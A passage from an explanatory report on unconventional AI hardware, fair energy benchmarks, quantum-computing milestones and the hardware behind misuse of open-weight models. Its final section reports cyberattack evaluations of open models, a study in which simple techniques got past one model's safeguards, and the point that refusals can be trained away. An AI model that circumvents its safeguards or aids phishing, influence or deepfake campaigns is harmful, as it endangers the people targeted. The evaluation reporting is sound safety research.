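Comparisons with the brain have a similar flaw when they ignore output. The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on hundreds, but the H100 produces far more text. People speak about 200 words per minute, so they use about 6 joules per word if the whole brain's energy counts. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on well-loaded Nvidia GPUs use less than that. The brain's clearer advantages are in memory and learning. He estimates that its connections hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest single accelerator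 in his survey. The brain also stays efficient while handling one conversation at a time.

Comparing a new chip with outdated hardware also overstates the chip's advantage. AIwire (2025) reported that the best speed for Llama 2 70B on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, rose 3.3-fold in a year, while the median speed doubled. A prototype five times faster than the best system at the start of that year would have been only 1.5 times faster than the best system at the end.

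Tests on small models don't reveal the memory problem of large ones. *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism* (2025) evaluates its design on a small image classifier and BERT-base, a text model from 2018 with 110 million parameters. At 8 bits per weight, BERT-base would fit in the memory of a single NorthPole chip. A 70-billion-parameter model is over 600 times larger, and most of the difficulty in running it lies in storing and moving its weights.

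That evaluation was also simulated, and simulation results depend heavily on what the designers include. Albireo's published speeds were close to its theoretical maximum, but Andrulis and colleagues calculated a much lower speed for AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, because the shapes of some of the network's layers left much of the hardware idle. Zhu and colleagues note that published efficiencies for optical processors differ by orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers choose different workloads and count different overheads.

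Finally, the two machines may not be equally accurate. In the Loihi 2 comparison, the more efficient model answered fewer test questions correctly. IBM's simulated analog version of Phi-3-mini lost some accuracy and was only as accurate as a 4-bit digital version. A fair comparison would therefore be with a chip running the 4-bit version, which needs less energy than one running the 16-bit original.

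### Who could run a fair test

Researchers with different expectations of emerging hardware largely agree that laboratory demonstrations are not enough to judge it. In *Written Evidence Submitted by the Institute of Photonics, University of Strathclyde*, Strain, Hurtado and colleagues make the case for optical and brain-inspired hardware, but accept that its impact depends on moving "beyond isolated demonstrations towards complete hardware systems". *Written evidence submitted by Professor George Constantinides* recommends measuring energy against the quality of the output on realistic workloads. Constantinides expects most near-term savings to come from digital chip designs and software.

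A fair test would meet these conditions:

- Both machines do the same task equally well, on the kind of work that customers actually have.
- A meter at the wall records all the electricity, including what goes to servers, lasers, networking and cooling.
- Each machine runs as fully loaded as it can at each of several response speeds.
- The rival is the best system on sale at the time, with current software and the shortest number format that preserves quality.

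Independent benchmarks already meet some of these requirements. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. The inputs average about 27,000 tokens and the typical output is about 150, so it tests long contexts as well as writing speed. It plots total output per megawatt against the speed each agent gets, which prevents a developer from choosing one flattering point. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes an open-source benchmark that its operators rerun continually because software changes so fast. The benchmark covers accelerators that the AI community can already use, so it doesn't include laboratory prototypes.

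ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab is meant to test the prototypes. It plans to assemble a new rack every six months, each built around one unproven technology, run real workloads on it, and compare it with commercial systems. Its early racks test older GPUs, optical switches and mixtures of accelerators, and Lumai's optical processors are due to follow. ARIA has put £50 million into the lab, and the UK government committed at least £20 million more in June 2026. Because ARIA also funds new hardware, the lab's results will be more convincing if it publishes the raw measurements.

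### The hardware lottery

Even careful benchmarks usually have to use a particular model, and most models were developed on GPUs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

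Transformers suit GPUs very well because they can process a whole training text at once through large matrix multiplications. If Hooker is right, testing an optical or thermodynamic chip on a transformer means using an algorithm that developed around GPUs. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write in Computer Architecture Today that companies build chips for the leading algorithms, which makes those algorithms even harder to displace.

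They also give the opposing view that matrix multiplication may have won on merit, because models built on it kept improving with more computation. A common platform then lets everyone benefit from each improvement. But they point out that a better algorithm can speed up a task as much as decades of better chips. One method for finding nearby points in a dataset gave a speedup similar to the 30,000-fold gain from hardware between the 1980s and 2020.

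Models designed for new hardware provide a limited test of Hooker's argument. The language model on Loihi 2, which avoids matrix multiplication, scored almost as well as a transformer of the same size. That suggests transformers aren't the only workable design, at least at 370 million parameters. Extropic's thermodynamic models did well on small black-and-white pictures but needed a neural network to handle colour photographs. Nobody has yet shown that either approach performs as well as transformers at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

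*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models may also be losing the hardware lottery because they lack efficient hardware. They are a doubtful example, because a diffusion model processes many tokens each time its weights are read, which suits a GPU. *Physical Foundation Models* accepts a much greater risk of lock-in. It argues that one trained model can now do so many tasks that much inference hardware no longer needs to be programmable. Fixed hardware might be extremely efficient, but it couldn't run new model designs.

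The hardware lottery explains why a good alternative might look bad on today's benchmarks, but it isn't evidence that any particular alternative is good. The fairest response is to set the same task and required quality for every hardware developer and let each choose its own model.

### Whether AI can write the missing software

The hardware lottery depends partly on software, and AI is making software much easier to write. Meta needed versions of PyTorch's operations for its own accelerator. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) used a system of AI agents that wrote code, tested it on the chip and revised it based on the errors. The system produced 481 of 568 operations, which together passed more than 20,000 tests. The goal was correct code, not fast code. The system could also work with a simulator of a chip that hadn't been built yet.

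Other agents have also produced fast code. In *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agent-written code matched expert hand-tuned programs on Google's TPUs. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model working on AMD's GPUs in about three days, a job that could otherwise take up to 12 months.

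Unfamiliar chips are harder for models to program because their training data contains few examples of code for them. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that wrote three programs for a Korean accelerator whose programming language was new and poorly documented. The agents summarised the documentation, measured the chip's behaviour and recorded which programs its compiler accepted. After 12 days, their programs ran 9.3 times faster on average than the official versions. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the weights, so little room for improvement remained.

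These results considerably weaken the software part of Hooker's argument, at least for digital chips. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a start-up that used agents to build a substitute for Nvidia's CUDA software in 10 hours for the chip company d-Matrix. But AI helps the incumbent too, as the report also quotes an Nvidia executive who says that agents are speeding up work on CUDA itself. Better code also cannot remove analog noise or turn an existing chatbot into a thermodynamic model, so someone would still have to train a new model.

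### From saved energy to better answers

Saving energy doesn't make a model more capable unless its operator can run more computation as a result. Electricity is often a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025 and draws 700 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous use would take about $2,000 of electricity, so a chip with the same price and speed that used no energy would reduce the combined cost by only 7 percent. But if a data centre can't get more power, using 2.5 times less energy per computation allows 2.5 times as much computation, provided its owner can buy the extra chips.

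The operator could use that computation to try each problem more often. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An operator who can now afford 10 attempts could make 25 with a 2.5-fold saving, or 1,000 with a full hundredfold saving:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
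|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 63% |

For the easier problem, the modest saving brings more than half the possible improvement, and returns diminish quickly after that. The harder problem needs close to the full hundredfold saving. Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve.

Real gains are smaller than these because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The operator also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Software tests and proof checkers can do this for code and mathematics, but there is no equivalent check for an essay or a business plan. Picking the most common answer fails when the model is usually wrong.

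Longer reasoning depends on speed as well as energy. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a chip that used a tenth of the energy but ran no faster would leave the user waiting just as long. Agents also spend time running programs and fetching documents, and faster text generation doesn't shorten that time.

### The measurement that would settle it

All of these complications come together in one quantity:

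energy per success = total energy at the wall ÷ number of tasks completed correctly

The energy needed for each successful result includes the energy used in failed attempts. Suppose a conventional system uses 1,000 joules per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a new machine uses 400 joules per attempt and succeeds 25 percent of the time. The new machine uses 2.5 times less energy per attempt, but it uses 1,600 joules per success, compared with 1,250 for the conventional system.

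Coding tasks with hidden tests would suit this measurement, because a computer can check the results. Each developer would choose the model that best suits its hardware, and the testers would repeat the comparison under several time limits. They would also report the price of each machine and the energy used for any special training. If an optical, analog or thermodynamic system used several times less energy per success than the best conventional system under most of those limits, its laboratory saving would have survived. If it used less energy only under the tightest limit, it would still be useful to people who need very fast answers but would do little to reduce AI's overall power use.

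## When could new kinds of hardware matter?

Most unconventional machines aren't ready for a fair energy test. Even a prototype that passed one could be years away from running a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer would still have to get through five stages:

1. Build a working chip that is large enough to be useful.
2. Find a factory that can make it in large numbers with few defects.
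3. Write software that lets other AI developers use it.
4. Install thousands of the chips in data centres, with the power, cooling and links they need.
5. Adapt existing models to the hardware, or design and train new ones for it.

The stages can overlap, since programmers can start work using a simulator before the chip exists. But a serious fault in the chip means returning to the first stage.

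### Two histories

Google's TPU had an unusually easy path into use. Its central component, a systolic array, passes numbers through a grid of multipliers so that the chip reads each number once and uses it many times. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the idea in the late 1970s, decades before neural networks created a large market for it. Google started the TPU project in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computation its data centres had to do. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPUs in 15 months, and the chips were in use by 2015.

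Those first TPUs could only run models that had already been trained. The second generation, in 2017, could also train models. In 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that it had trained on 6,144 fourth-generation TPUs. Getting to that point took nine years from the start of the project, even though Google used ordinary digital transistors, wrote its own software, owned the data centres and was its own customer.

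Newer conventional chips have progressed faster. OpenAI's first published results for Jalapeño included models with up to a trillion parameters, because the models and much of the software existed before the chip. An optical or analog chip that can run existing models would get some of the same benefit, but a thermodynamic chip that needs new models would not.

IBM's brain-inspired chips have taken longer to develop than the TPU. TrueNorth, which had a million spiking neurons, appeared in 2014, and NorthPole followed in 2023. The designs became more like conventional chips, which allowed them to run a language model with 8 billion parameters by 2025, eleven years after TrueNorth. That model is far smaller than the leading ones.

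Manufacturing can also delay a good design. According to *RTA*, the UK government's briefing on future computing, a new technology must offer clear advantages before companies will change expensive production processes and complex supply chains. This is a bigger obstacle for chips that need new materials, such as dense analog memories, than for chips made with standard transistors.

### Where each family stands

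By late 2026, the five families had reached very different stages:

| Family | In commercial use with large models | Working prototypes | Simulated or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | None | IBM processors with 120 to 156 qubits, which customers use through the cloud | Large error-corrected machines |
| Brain-inspired | None | NorthPole, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Loihi 2, with 370 million | A 120-billion-parameter model on two NorthPole racks |
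| Analog in-memory | None | Research chips holding up to tens of millions of weights | Models with billions of weights |
| Optical | Links between machines | Processors from Lightmatter, Q.ANT and Lumai | Lightmatter's full optical computer, in 2030 or later |
| Thermodynamic | None | Extropic's first chip, with a handful of pbits, and Normal Computing's CN101 | Extropic's Z1, which has gone to the factory, and a billion-pbit cluster |

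Optical links are the furthest along because they improve the machines that data centres already use. Optical processors come next, although their developers have published few details about the large models that run on them. Analog memory has the widest gap between prototypes and simulations. A 70-billion-parameter language model has over 1,500 times as many weights as the speech-recognition network that ran on analog chips in 2023.

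Scarce hardware also delays the software. In *Oral evidence* (2026) to the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Eiman Kanjo of Nottingham Trent University describes trying to fit analog chips into complete systems. Kanjo's group has to simulate the chips on digital hardware because it can't get real ones.

### What IBM's quantum computers did in 2026

On 30 July 2026, IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* defines quantum advantage as a computation that conventional computers can't do alone and whose result researchers can rigorously validate.

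Two of the demonstrations simulated physics. Researchers working with the software company Qedma followed the behaviour of quantum systems of up to 74 qubits. Several leading conventional methods gave inconsistent answers for the same systems, according to IBM (2026). In a separate announcement, IBM (2026) described working with the company Algorithmiq to simulate an uneven quantum material.

The third, with the University of Chicago, was a sampling task designed to make its results easier to check. The team began with a circuit that ordinary computers can simulate, which gave a trusted baseline, and then added gates that make simulation hard. They used extra qubits to detect errors throughout. By discarding runs that failed these checks, they cut the effective error per gate about tenfold in a computation on 70 logical qubits. But this method doesn't correct errors, and longer runs are less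 likely to pass every check, so a long computation would have to discard almost all of its runs.

In September, researchers at the start-up BlueQubit reported using 61 qubits of IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor to draw a million samples from a random circuit in 19 seconds. They estimated that the same task would take about 110 years on Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer until 2024 (Starr, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*).

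Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in the 1 December revision of *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*. They report collecting a million samples from 78 qubits in 22 seconds. They calculate that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 1,200 years, even with over 100 million times more memory than it has. The team used free computing credits from IBM, but anyone can rent the same processor and repeat the experiment with the published code.

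These estimates assume today's best simulation methods, and better ones could reduce them sharply. In *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, Hernández (2026) reports that conventional methods were more accurate than a quantum annealer, a specialised type of quantum machine, on some models of disordered magnets.

Random-circuit sampling and generative AI both produce samples from a complicated distribution. A generative model learns its distribution from data, but in this experiment the researchers picked the gates at random and trained nothing. The output is a list of 78-bit strings that describe nothing outside the circuit.

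The samples are also almost entirely noise. Sedrakyan and colleagues estimate the circuit's fidelity, a measure of how accurately it ran, at 0.00018. In a simple model of the errors, this is equivalent to 180 of the million samples coming from the intended distribution and the rest being noise. A statistical test can detect a signal this faint, but a chatbot with that error rate would be useless. Each of the circuit's 40 rounds of gates reduced the fidelity by about 18 percent, so another 40 rounds would leave roughly one good sample in 17 million.

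The two physics simulations don't generate text or images either, but they are closer to the most plausible use of quantum computers in AI, which is supplying training data for scientific models.

### When error-corrected machines may arrive

Longer quantum computations will need fault tolerance, which means correcting errors faster than they build up. IBM (2026) expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant machine, Starling, in 2029. Quantinuum has the same target for its Apollo machine (Disrupts, *Quantinuum maps fault-tolerant quantum path to Apollo by 2029*). In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business and the start-up QuEra set out a faster schedule of two years (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*).

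DARPA, the US defence research agency, is testing whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if its computations are worth more than it costs. Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that six companies have reached the final stage, out of more than 20 that DARPA has assessed. Micah Stoutimore, who manages the programme, said in October that DARPA "increasingly" expects someone to succeed by 2033. This is better evidence than a company's own schedule because government experts have examined the plans. But four of the six companies have only just begun the final stage, in which the experts test their hardware.

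The companies' past record is weaker than it first looks. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, of which 27 are delivered, 21 are pending and only 2 have slipped. However, some of the delivered milestones were never predictions. For example, the tracker's announcement date for Atom Computing's 1,180-qubit machine is the day the company revealed the finished machine. For other entries, the only evidence is the company's own claim. The pending milestones include some of the hardest, such as Google's plan for a million physical qubits, which has no date.

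Developers have predicted qubit counts better than they have predicted when useful machines will arrive. In 2020 IBM promised a 1,121-qubit processor by 2023 and delivered it on time. Yet BlueQubit's experiment ran on a newer IBM processor with only 120 qubits, because lower error rates matter more than the number of qubits. PsiQuantum, which is now in DARPA's final stage, once aimed to have a useful machine by the middle of this decade, but its 2024 agreement with the Australian government set a later target of the end of 2027.

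An error-corrected quantum computer in 2029 would still do very little computation by the standards of generative AI. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. Even if each gate did as much work as one floating-point operation, the total would be less than a thousandth of the 140 billion operations that a 70-billion-parameter language model needs for one token. The machine could help with text only through an algorithm that needs far fewer steps, and nobody has shown such an advantage on ordinary text. The US Department of War expects the first military benefits to come from chemistry, materials science and physics, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026).

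### What outside experts expect

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is examining whether silicon photonics and neuromorphic computing could realistically reduce AI's energy use, and when breakthroughs might come. At the first hearing of its *Low-energy computing* inquiry, on 17 June 2026, witnesses' estimates ranged from three to twenty years.

Martin Trefzer, who studies brain-inspired systems at the University of York, doesn't expect neuromorphic chips to replace the hardware in data centres in the short or medium term. He expects the first benefits in edge devices such as sensors and hearing aids, where the new chips would work alongside conventional electronics. In his experience, a viable prototype for a specific use takes two to five years, and he counts ten years or more as long term. When the committee's chair asked whether the technology could affect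 AI companies' business models within three to five years, he said he believed so. He may have been thinking of his other suggestion that neuromorphic methods could make today's models more efficient to train.

Sergei Turitsyn, who directs a photonics institute at Aston University, was more optimistic about optical computing. He expects optical accelerators to be multiplying matrices alongside electronic chips in data centres within three to five years, between 2029 and 2031. That fits Lightmatter's plan for a full optical computer in 2030 or later. He said the lack of software was one immediate obstacle. Kanjo thought the technology might not be ready even in 10 or 20 years, but added that photonics and analog computing were outside her expertise.

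All three have a professional interest in the answer. Trefzer and Turitsyn work on the technologies they were assessing and argued for more research support. Kanjo specialises in running small models on digital devices and told the committee that Britain should lead in that area for now. Trefzer's caution about data centres carries some weight because a bolder prediction would have served his field better. He also said that building a quantum computer to run a contemporary AI model "would be crazy" if the goal is to save energy, though he isn't an expert on quantum computers.

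Studies of the whole field don't predict that a single machine will take over. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre looked at 15 emerging approaches to AI, including new hardware. According to Horton (2026), *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, the centre expects progress to come from combining approaches, particularly in post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text), tool use and system design. All three mainly involve software. The centre also found that heavy investment in current methods may temporarily hide the potential of newer ones. It wrote the study to advise the government on national security, so it had a reason to stress possibilities that others might miss.

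The British government also expects hybrids, according to its February 2025 briefing. It has an interest in promoting British research, which it ranks first in the world for influence in quantum and optical computing, but it acknowledges that Britain is weaker at turning that research into products.

The firmest negative forecast is from Gartner (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on technology spending. It predicted in August that no large-scale business use of AI will run on quantum hardware by 2028, and that fault-tolerant quantum computers will remain a research project for AI through 2030. Gartner used the forecast to urge companies to keep their quantum and AI budgets separate. The 2028 prediction is fairly safe, because IBM and Quantinuum don't expect their first fault-tolerant machines until 2029. The 2030 prediction is bolder, since it implies that those machines will be too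 small to run AI economically even if they arrive on time.

### Whether AI will get there first

These dates matter more if AI is about to change quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. If forecasts like this are roughly right, those systems will run on conventional chips, perhaps with optical links between them. Hardware that arrives in 2033 would come after the decisive period in these forecasts. It would also have to compete with conventional chips that offer about 16 times today's performance per dollar, if that measure kept growing at its recent rate of 49 percent a year.

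But AI could also make the new hardware available sooner. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis for investors, estimates that AI is cutting chip design time from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed in nine months.

That is fast, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. More than a decade ago, Google designed, manufactured and installed its first TPU in only 15 months without AI agents. Both companies were building a specialised chip for their own use, which is quicker than designing one for many customers.

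Chip designers will soon have much more help from AI. The three main suppliers of design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now offer AI agents. Synopsys has seven specialised agents and planned to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, is preparing an AI design kit that draws on its knowledge of its own factories, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*. But the suppliers mean different things by "autonomous", and *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that older tools still check the work of all the agents.

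Faster design would help immature hardware most, because it needs more attempts. Suppose a new type of chip needs three generations before it is good enough, and each takes 21 months to design and 9 months to make and test. If each generation starts only after the previous one has been tested, all three take seven and a half years. Cutting each design to 9 months reduces the total to four and a half years. Even if design took no time, making and testing the three generations would still take 27 months.

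Developers of unconventional chips may not get the full benefit of AI design tools. According to Huxiu, a main barrier is the lack of data, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. AI systems have even fewer examples of optical or thermodynamic chips to learn from. Better materials would also help, for example in memory cells that hold their charge longer or drift less. AI could suggest candidate materials quickly, but researchers would still have to make them, test how they age and persuade a factory to adopt them. Nvidia and other conventional chipmakers would also be using the same design tools.

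The Turing Institute's study adds that automating AI research could greatly increase the number of ideas that researchers pursue at once. Unconventional hardware might then develop much faster than its history suggests. In that case, though, AI would become more capable first and help produce the new hardware, which could then improve AI further.

### Milestones to watch

A few observable events would show whether each family is on course:

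- For thermodynamic chips, the first is a measurement of Z1's total power while it generates images. The second is a text model on Extropic's planned 2027 cluster whose predictions keep improving as it grows.
- For optical processors, it is a published result from ARIA's tests of Lumai's servers, with the energy measured for the whole system. A large cloud company using optical processors for everyday customer requests by 2031 would confirm Turitsyn's forecast.
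- For analog memory, it is a machine that stores at least a billion weights in analog form and generates text, with the converters and digital parts included in its energy use.
- For brain-inspired chips, it is a mass-produced device, such as a hearing aid or a robot, that runs a language model for longer on one battery than its best digital rival.
- For quantum computers, it is an error-corrected computation of around 100 million gates by 2029, followed by DARPA's confirmation by 2033 that a machine is worth more than it costs. The milestone that matters most for generative models could come before DARPA's verdict. It would be a chemistry model, trained on data from a quantum computer, that predicts laboratory measurements better than one trained on the best conventional simulations.

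## What near-term hardware changes mean for misuse

Most of these milestones are years away, but people can already misuse generative models with the hardware on sale today. Better hardware can give them a more capable model, produce more output for the same money, or let them run a model privately, where no company can see or refuse their requests. Conventional chips already do all three. How much each one matters depends on the crime, because computation is not the main obstacle to many crimes.

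### What fits on a gaming card

A personal machine has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. At 4 bits each, 30 billion weights take 15 GB, which fits on a gaming card. A trillion weights take 500 GB, which is more than fifteen of Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 cards can hold.

In August 2025, when an RTX 5090 cost under $2,500, Epoch AI calculated the largest model that one gaming card could run, using the formula

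memory needed = weights + key-value cache + software overhead

The estimate allowed 0.54 bytes per weight, about 7.1 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and about 2.1 GB for overhead. On these figures, a model with 27 billion weights needs 23.8 GB, so it just fits on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. The RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion weights. Longer texts lower these limits because they need a larger cache. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 16 GB for its cache, which leaves room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion weights.

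The newer card raised the limit by a factor of about 1.5, but the models themselves have changed much more. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, collected test scores for over 5,000 open models. The size a model needed to average 35 percent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The scores came from a leaderboard that closed in February 2025, so this probably describes 2024 better than 2025, and some developers may have tuned small models to the tests. Even so, private use seems to have become more powerful mainly because models shrank, and less because gaming cards improved.

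The largest open-weight models have grown far too big for a single consumer graphics card. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 44 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $110,000 at the 2025 price. Few individuals would buy that many, but anyone can rent data-centre GPUs by the hour. The model's developer still can't monitor someone who rents them, although the company that owns the GPUs could cut off a customer it caught misusing the model.

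### How far open models trail the best ones

A private user also has to wait for someone to publish the weights. The most capable models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer or its partners. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed them by an average of four months between January and May 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

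This test was generous because the researchers counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The real lag may be even longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

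In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one gaming card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months. The lag ranged from 6.3 months on a general index of ability to 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate, but Epoch AI's May data allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 that is small enough for an RTX 5090, scored 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3), which suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, though each score is uncertain by several points. Someone with a gaming card is probably about a year behind the best closed models, while someone who rents a cluster may be only four to six months behind.

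### The lag in cyberattacks

The most detailed measurements of how far open-weight models lag the frontier in a dangerous skill come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks, ranging from problems for people with little experience to ones for experts with more than ten years of it, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far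 as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

In *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST found that the model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model released four months earlier, but that its overall abilities were six months behind.

The open models also cost less to use:

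| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One network attack of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Each short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Each short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

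These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which include profit margins, so they don't show what the hardware costs. For its $1.19, DeepSeek V4-Pro also made much less progress in the network attack than Opus 4.5.

Not every open model matches the top American models in cyberattack ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in a joint UK–US assessment in July, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. One benchmark in that assessment requires a model to turn a given vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

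Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of the gap. Its weights became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with a restricted Anthropic model from June. On a small simulated network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Ten attempts are too few for that difference to be meaningful, but the two models are clearly in the same range. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

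AISI concludes that open models have become more capable but that their lag has stayed broadly the same. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

Safeguards do little to lengthen the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would not have solved the problem, because anyone who has a model's weights can usually train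 the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### Four campaigns on old chips

Puri also estimated how much hardware a malicious user needs for four kinds of campaign, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Each simulation took its scale from real events:

- **Phishing:** deceptive emails to about 1,000 employees, based on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million.
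- **Influence:** about 65,000 posts in two weeks, the output of a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit.
- **Voice cloning:** a live phone conversation in an imitated voice, with each reply ready within a second or two.
- **Sexual imagery:** about 100,000 fake nude images, based on the app DeepNude, which people downloaded over 95,000 times in its first week in 2019.

Puri measured the computation and memory traffic needed to generate text, images and speech on a V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. Puri then simulated each campaign many times, randomly varying its length and size, to get a range of requirements. To allow for anything the simulation left out, Puri multiplied the top of each range by ten and divided the bottom by ten.

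A single V100 or the M2 Ultra chip in Apple's desktop computers could cover much of each range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the highest estimates. The hardware for these campaigns has therefore existed for years, and they do not require a new kind of chip.

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but cites studies that offer some evidence that they are. In those studies, people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 percent of the time, and a model with 7 billion weights was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. The simulations also left out some of the hardest work. In the phishing case, Puri assumed that the attacker already controlled email accounts inside the company.

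Puri also reports that ordinary business and scientific uses need more computation than any of the four campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop legitimate work. The overlap is plausible, but some of the figures look wrong. Puri estimates that transcribing 160 hours of call-centre audio takes at most 10^14 operations, which an H100 could perform in a tenth of a second at its peak speed. Generating 65,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 9 × 10^16 operations by the usual formula, or 900 times as many.

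### Where computation is the bottleneck

Cheaper computation can reduce the cost of a criminal campaign by no more than computation's share of that cost, a limit analogous to Amdahl's law in computing. If computation makes up 5 percent of the cost, making it free would lower the total by only 5 percent. The rest is spent on things like stolen data, accounts, people and ways to collect money.

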